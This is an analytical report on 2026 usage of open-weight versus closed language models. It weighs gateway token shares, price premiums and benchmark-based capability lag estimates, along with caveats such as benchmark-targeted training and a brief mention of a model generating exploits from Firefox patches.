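- **Tools and earlier work.** Companies tune their instructions to one model and build on features that only its developer offers. Nagle says that replacing such a system can cost more in the short run even if it saves money later.

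Buyers' fear of error is harder to separate from a model's ability. In the earlier break-even example, where a failure cost $18, a closed model had to succeed five percentage points more often to justify costing $0.90 more per task. If a failure costs $900, it only has to succeed a tenth of a percentage point more often. The same premium can therefore reflect a large or tiny difference in success rates, and a buyer who only believes there is a difference will pay it too.

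Vercel has argued that customers spend more where mistakes are more serious, but its own figures make this doubtful as a general rule. In April, back-office agents used 15% of tokens and received 6% of spending, so their tokens cost well under half the average. By June their tokens cost nearly three times the average. Back-office mistakes are unlikely to have become that much more serious in two months. It is more plausible that the customers changed or that Vercel sorted their applications differently. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter customers in late 2025 paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for legal work and $1.40 for search engine optimisation. Many of the legal requests may have been casual questions, but prices clearly don't follow the stakes of each field.

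The premium reading is more convincing on a gateway than elsewhere. Vercel's customers switch models easily and often, so habit and paperwork should hold them back less than they hold back a company with a single annual contract. Most of these customers' spending still went to Anthropic, so many of them probably found Claude better for some of their work, though the premium doesn't show how much better.

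### What usage data can support

Continued use is good evidence that a model is adequate for a particular task. The evidence is strongest when customers pay for the model, have tried alternatives and could easily switch. If a company still uses GLM 5.2 to write routine code after three months, the model is good enough for that code at its price. It may still fail at harder work, and another model may do the same job better.

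Low use is much weaker evidence of inadequacy, because many customers have never tried the model. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of companies used only one model in a given month. Most of those that used several still had over 90% of their usage on one model.

Usage can also help estimate how much a difference between models is worth to buyers. Suppose a closed model costs $0.90 more per task than an open-weight one. A customer who has tried both and stays with the closed model values its advantages at $0.90 or more, and one who leaves values them at less. If 30% stay at that price difference and 45% stay when it falls to $0.40, then 15% of customers value the advantages at between $0.40 and $0.90. With enough price changes, a researcher could work out what each group of buyers would pay for the advantages. Those amounts would still include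 the value of brand and everything else in ξ.

If users switch to open-weight models for most simple code changes but hardly any large redesigns, a reasonable first guess is that the models are not good enough for the redesigns. The best clue to the cause is what later gets users to switch for redesigns too. If a price cut does not get them to switch but a better open-weight model at the same price does, ability was probably the obstacle. If neither works, the reason may be a contract, a security rule or a lack of testing.

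### The most useful measures

The best measure is the number of tasks each model completes successfully, such as code changes that engineers accept or support cases that customers don't reopen. Long answers don't inflate this number. Aubakirova and colleagues similarly expect customers to focus more on the cost of a successful outcome than on the cost of a token.

Comparing models by completed tasks can still mislead if customers give them different work. Suppose an open-weight model succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a closed model succeeds at 98% and 80%. If nine tenths of the open-weight model's tasks are easy and four fifths of the closed model's are hard, the open-weight model succeeds at 91.5% of its tasks overall and the closed model at 83.6%. The closed model looks worse even though it is better at both kinds of task. A company can avoid this problem by assigning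 a small random sample of its tasks to each model.

The next measure is the share of paid use within one type of task. Leaving out free offers removes many trials, and looking at a single type of task reduces the effect of a changing mix of work. The type has to be narrow. A share of bug fixes in existing code would be more useful than a share of all coding, which includes both trivial fixes and difficult projects. It would still reflect price and reputation, and a researcher would need to count requests or finished fixes instead of tokens.

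If two models cost the same and customers leave one much faster than the other, price can't explain the difference. But few open-weight and closed models cost the same, so this comparison can rarely be made between them.

Retention is also a poor guide to which model is more capable. In 2025, Tunguz found that Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash both kept 40–50% of their users after a month, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was a cheap model well below the best available. Aubakirova and colleagues found that people who started using GPT-4o Mini at its launch in July 2024 stayed much longer than those who started later. Both groups used the same model, so its capability can't explain the difference.

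Some customers keep using an older model even when its successor has the same brand and nearly the same price. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet cost almost exactly as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better on benchmarks, and quickly took much of the older model's use, but demand for 3.7 remained substantial. Some customers may have found that the older model suited their work better, and others may not have got round to changing. A closed model could keep customers in the same way after an equally priced open-weight model had become more capable.

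## How measured capability gaps compare with usage shares

Most direct tests put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones in 2026. That lag did not shrink in proportion to the growth in usage. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April to over 70% in the October edition of Vercel's index, but the best open-weight model was still about three months behind in early December.

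### The lag in months

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, published the most recent estimate on 3 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open-weight release and looked up when a publicly available closed model first did as well. If O is the open-weight model's score and C(s) is the best closed score available by day s, the lag on day t is

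lag = t − (first day s on which C(s) ≥ O)

The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. Raschka chose the index because it puts models from different years on a common scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag on that day | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | – |
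| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | 177 days |

These lags have not steadily grown or shrunk since 2024, though five releases are too few to rule out a trend. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, ahead of K3.1 Pro at 337 and Ergo at 323.

An open-weight model's lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it is shortest at launch. K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 in a month.

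Epoch AI, a research group, avoids this problem by averaging the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average gap in ECI score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

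The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. The researchers repeatedly resampled the benchmark results, recalculated the scores each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the samples. When they required a higher score, which is close to Raschka's rule, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. K2.6 had not caught up under the strict rule but probably had under the generous one.

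Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025. The lag was slightly shorter when closed models still had most of the usage.

Estimates for cybersecurity vary more. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index and matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two older models, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they were four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

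The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, found that GLM 5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than it was overall. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the model was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities together in July. Its overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One benchmark in the assessment gives a model a software vulnerability and tests whether it can build a complete attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A model three months behind on a general index can evidently be much further behind on a particular skill.

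Some analysts think open-weight models are taking less time to catch up with each new kind of closed model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into eras. Each era begins when a closed developer releases a new kind of model, and open-weight developers then work out how to copy it. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning era in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the agentic era.

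Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed models halves with each era. But GPT-5.2, a closed model from the start of the agentic era, scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the researchers' tests, and open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

### Gaps on particular tasks

Mozilla's September 2026 compilation shows near parity on some tasks and large gaps on others.

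| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Building websites and interfaces (Frontend Code Arena) | Kimi K3, ranked first at its debut with 1679 Elo | Ranked lower |
| Working in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Kimi K3, 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 |
| Resolving real software-engineering tickets (FrontierSWE) | Kimi K3, 81.2 | Claude Fable 5, 86.6 |
| Professional knowledge work (GDPval-AA v2) | Kimi K3, 92 Elo lower | Claude Fable 5 |
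| Finding several facts in a million-token text | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89% |

Elo is a rating system from chess that turns wins in head-to-head comparisons into points. Under the usual formula, a model rated 92 points higher should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) = 63%

of comparisons. Fable 5 should therefore produce the better piece of professional work about five times in eight. A law firm might pay a lot for that difference, while a company that drafts routine memos might not notice it.

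The retrieval gap is the largest in the table, and the closed model in that pair was two months older than the open-weight one. Retrieval matters for agents, which often have to find earlier details in a long history of their own work. But the gap comes from a single pair of models, so the result for V4 Pro may not hold for Kimi K3 or other open-weight models.

Mozilla also estimated the gap in terms of how long a task models can handle, using data from METR, a group that rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Mozilla's fit gives a lag of about 4.4 months. The longest task that closed models can complete half the time doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment closed models can handle tasks about

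2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

times as long. If the best closed model manages twelve-hour tasks, the best open-weight one manages tasks of about seven hours. Both can do a two-hour job, and neither can reliably do one that takes a week. Only tasks between the two limits require the closed model.

In the same fit, the task length for open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Epoch's average lag was longer in early 2026 than in previous years, which gives little support to that forecast.

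Open-weight models can lag further behind on tests that few developers train for. Epoch AI tested visual and spatial reasoning by asking models about 60 photos of people assembling IKEA furniture. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag on this test at about seven months, although the best scores overall had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

### Why the measures may be wrong

The models' developers ran most of the tests in Mozilla's task comparison, and a developer can choose the settings and supporting software that suit its own model. When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, outsiders could already test it through the company's API, although Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, warned that nobody outside Moonshot could check its launch scores until the weights came out. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model an independent score of 55 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which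 combines ten tests.

Training aimed at the benchmarks is a more serious problem. Developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises scores faster than general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight benchmarks with private questions and nine with public ones. Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. The private benchmarks may also test different skills, so benchmark training may not explain the whole difference. Epoch's researchers still cite weaker results on private tests as one reason their own estimate may be too low.

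Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined tests, but their own staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools and largely to the limits of benchmarks. By contrast, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that AI researchers were still using GLM 5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple to run. The researchers would probably have stopped using it sooner if it were good only at tests.

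Measured capability also depends on the version of the index. K3 scored 57 in September (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). By late October, it was listed at 44 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, at 55 (Schock, 2026, *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*). K3's score fell because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index from version to version, so comparing K3's old 57 with K3.1 Pro's 55 would wrongly suggest that the newer model was weaker.

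Even two current indexes from the same firm give different results for K3.1 Pro. On the Progress Index, it was level with Claude Fable 5.1. On the Intelligence Index, it was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so applying Raschka's rule to the Intelligence Index would give K3.1 Pro a lag of 43 days at the release of its weights, instead of the published 64.

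All these estimates use public release dates, but closed developers may have had the same ability earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also consider that Anthropic may have finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. If so, Amazon's Ergo, which matched Fable 5's score, was about 291 days behind Anthropic's internal models on 3 December, rather than the 177 days measured from public release dates. Open-weight developers also hold models back before release, so the gap between developers could be smaller.

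Safety measures also distort some comparisons. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, so a low score on a hacking test would partly reflect that decision. Mozilla notes that the general scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are for the deployed systems, including fallbacks, and these systems may score lower than the main models would alone.

### Lag and share side by side

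If a narrowing capability gap had caused the rise in open-weight usage, estimates of the gap should have fallen as the share grew. The table lists dated estimates of the gap next to the open-weight share on Vercel's gateway, from Vercel, Vaughan-Nichols and heise online.

| Period in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Gap between the best open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | 4 months or 8 ECI points, averaged over January to May (Epoch AI) |
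| June | 29% | About 6 months for GLM 5.2 (NIST) |
| July | 36% | 95 days on 27 July (Raschka) |
| August | 56% | 5 ECI points on 1 September (Mozilla) |
| September | Over 70% | At most 160 days on 30 September (calculated from Raschka's figures) |
| December | – | 93 days on 3 December (Raschka) |

The estimates come from different tests, so a difference between rows may not reflect a real change in the gap. Comparisons within one index are more reliable.

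Epoch's index gives the best evidence that the gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed, from an average of 8 points early in the year to 5 on 1 September. But the gap on a single day depends heavily on who released a model last. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, it was 6.1 points behind the best closed model in Epoch's data. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8. The September gap may have been unusually small because Moonshot had released K3's weights five weeks earlier. Even if the narrowing was real, three points is a modest change compared with the fivefold rise in open-weight models' share of tokens.

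Raschka's figures suggest that the lag could have grown between July and September, when usage rose fastest and the open-weight share roughly doubled. Kimi K3 matched a score that closed models had first reached on 23 April, which put the lag at 95 days in late July. Without a better open-weight release, it would have reached 160 days by the end of September. Newer open-weight models may have kept it below that, but a large fall from 95 days would have required a model much better than K3.

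The reverse happened the previous winter, when models improved but usage changed little. Between mid-December and late April, the best open-weight score in Epoch's data rose from 146.5 (DeepSeek V3.2) to 151.6 (Kimi K2.6), and the best closed score rose from 154.2 (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro). The gap barely changed, from 7.7 to 7.8 points, while the open-weight share on Vercel's gateway rose only from under 10% to 11%.

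Open-weight models could have become good enough for many buyers even while their lag behind closed models held steady. With a constant lag of four months, the best open-weight model in September can do what the best closed model could do in May. After the five-point gain over the winter, open-weight models may still have been below the level many buyers needed, and the next releases may have passed it.

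Epoch's estimate can't be used to test this for the release that started the rise, because its data list DeepSeek's V4 models without an ECI score. The measures also track the best open-weight model, which is often not the one customers use most. For example, a customer who switches from Gemini to DeepSeek's cheap V4 Flash raises the open-weight share without changing the measured lag.

Generating more tokens for the same work may also inflate the share. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, about 1.7 times the median of 87 million for similar models.

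By December, closed models had pulled further ahead. K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index in October and 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Another version change might explain part of the wider gap, but the best closed score on the Progress Index also rose faster, by about 14 points between 9 June and 1 September and by about 31 in the following three months. A three-month lag therefore equaled roughly twice as many points in December as in September.

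Vercel's shares for October to December would help test whether the capability gap affects usage. If the open-weight share kept rising while closed models extended their capability lead, a narrowing gap could not explain the rise. If the share fell, some customers were probably moving work back to closed models because those models were more capable, unless prices had also changed.

### Claims about who leads

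Under Vercel's counting rule for July and August, all of the open-weight share on its gateway came from Chinese developers. That doesn't show that China has overtaken the United States in AI, because the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind the best closed model in December. By the same capability measures, Chinese developers do lead in open-weight models, since K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of Ergo, the best American one. A ban on Chinese models would therefore set back American users of the most capable open-weight models by about three months.

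A model several months behind the best ones can still do harm. Epoch's researchers found in October that GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. It did this for six releases, although open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Defenders have to worry about what an attacker's model can do, even if better models exist and few people use it.

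Investors disagree about what the rise in open-weight usage means for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that models will become a commodity, with many sellers offering nearly the same product and making little profit. The rapidly rising open-weight share makes this outcome look closer, but a steady lag in open-weight capability means that closed developers still have several months in which nobody else sells an equally capable model.

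Several months can cover most of a model's commercial life. If the six-week half-life that Cawley reports applied from launch, a closed model would process 78% of its lifetime tokens in the first 93 days (1 − 2^(−93/42)) and 95% in the first 177 days. An open-weight model that arrives three months later would compete mostly with the closed model's successors. The true percentages are probably lower, because models take time to gain customers and many companies switch more slowly.

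A lead in capability doesn't guarantee high profits, however. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". K3.1 Pro launched at half the per-token price of Opus 5.5. A customer can use that offer to bargain with Anthropic without moving any work to K3.1 Pro, and the usage figures wouldn't reflect this. The closed developer can charge that customer only as much extra as its better model is worth to them.

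The share could also keep growing for reasons unrelated to who has the best model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will gain share in repetitive automation, and calls their long-term path "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". If that is right, one company could process most of the world's tokens while another still had the most capable model. An investor would then need to know how much spending goes to work that only the leading model can do.
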